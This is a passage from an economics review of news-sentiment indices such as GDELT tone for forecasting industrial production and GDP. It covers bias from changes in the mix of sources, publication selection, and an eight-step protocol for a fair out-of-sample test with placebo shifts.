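In GDELT, an apparent change in the relationship between tone and growth may come from a change in sources. Monthly tone might normally have a standard deviation of 0.3. If a new mix of publishers made it 0.3 point more positive, as in the articles that Klimin recovered, every month would look one standard deviation better than it was. A model that adds 0.2 point of growth per standard deviation would then forecast 0.2 point too high until its coefficients adjusted. This would raise a typical error from 0.60 to 0.63, a 5% increase that is far larger than any gain in the GDELT studies of industrial production.

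### Which results get published

Selective publication can inflate the average published gain even if every study is sound. Suppose that news really cuts the RMSE by 1%, that each study's estimate has a standard error of 3 percentage points, and that journals publish only gains significant at the one-sided 5% level. About 9% of the studies would be published, and their average gain would be 6.3%.

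There is some direct evidence of selection. The German bank HypoVereinsbank once published an index that counted the word "Rezession" in three publications, but soon dropped it. Ulbricht and colleagues found no press reports of the index after 5 July 2001. Later comparisons draw on the indices that survived, because an abandoned index leaves no record of later failures. In their literature review, Tilly and colleagues note that most publications favour media sentiment. They name one critical paper, in which Schaer and co-authors call for more careful benchmarks and testing. Either selection or real predictive power could produce this imbalance.

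Researchers do publish disappointing results. Iselin and Siliverstovs reported that a recession-word index helped to forecast GDP in Switzerland but not in Germany. Selective emphasis may be more common than suppression. Barbaglia and colleagues report "significant improvements" in the abstract of their American study, but put the 1.2% limit for industrial production and the plots of episodic gains in the appendices.

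When journals favor statistically significant results, published studies with small samples usually show the largest gains, because only a large gain is significant in a small sample. The GDELT studies of industrial production have some of the shortest samples in the table and the smallest gains, so this selection probably explains little of their results. It could matter more for the double-digit gains at 12 months.

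### A fair test for GDELT

The United States is the best place to test GDELT on industrial production, because past vintages of the index are free and the surveys have exact release dates. A fair test would follow these steps:

1. Freeze the news data. Store one copy of the GKG files with their 15-minute time stamps. Choose the themes, sources, scores and treatment of duplicates before comparing any series with output, and mark June 2025 as incomplete.
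2. Fix the target and the dates. Forecast the first official growth figure on the 15th of the month, at the end of the month and on the day before release. Use only articles that GDELT had recorded by then.
3. Build the benchmark from vintages. Include past output, hours worked, the national and regional factory surveys, and share, bond and commodity prices, each as it stood on the forecast date. Score a forecast of zero growth and the economists' consensus alongside it.
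4. Add news and change nothing else. If the news forecast is an average of six models, the benchmark should also be an average of six.
5. Refit everything at each date, including the article filter, the scaling, the choice of predictors, the number of factors and the penalties.
6. Run a placebo test. Shift the news series by at least a year relative to the other data, moving the months that fall off one end to the other, and repeat the whole procedure for each of the more than 100 possible shifts. If the misaligned news improves the forecasts on average, something is leaking. If the real gain is not larger than nearly all the placebo gains, chance could explain it.
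7. Report the error for every month, along with RMSE and mean absolute error, with and without 2020. Leave 2020 out of the scoring first, then out of the fitting as well.
8. Publish the code and every variant tried, then post new forecasts before each release.

If the first model uses 48 of the GKG's 140 months, 92 remain for testing, or 80 without 2020. With the same variability as in the 60-month example, the RMSE would have to fall by about 9% for the Diebold-Mariano statistic to reach 1.96. The test could detect a large gain but would probably miss one of 1% or 2%. Running it in several countries would help, but ten countries would provide much less than ten times the information because they share global shocks and much of the same news.
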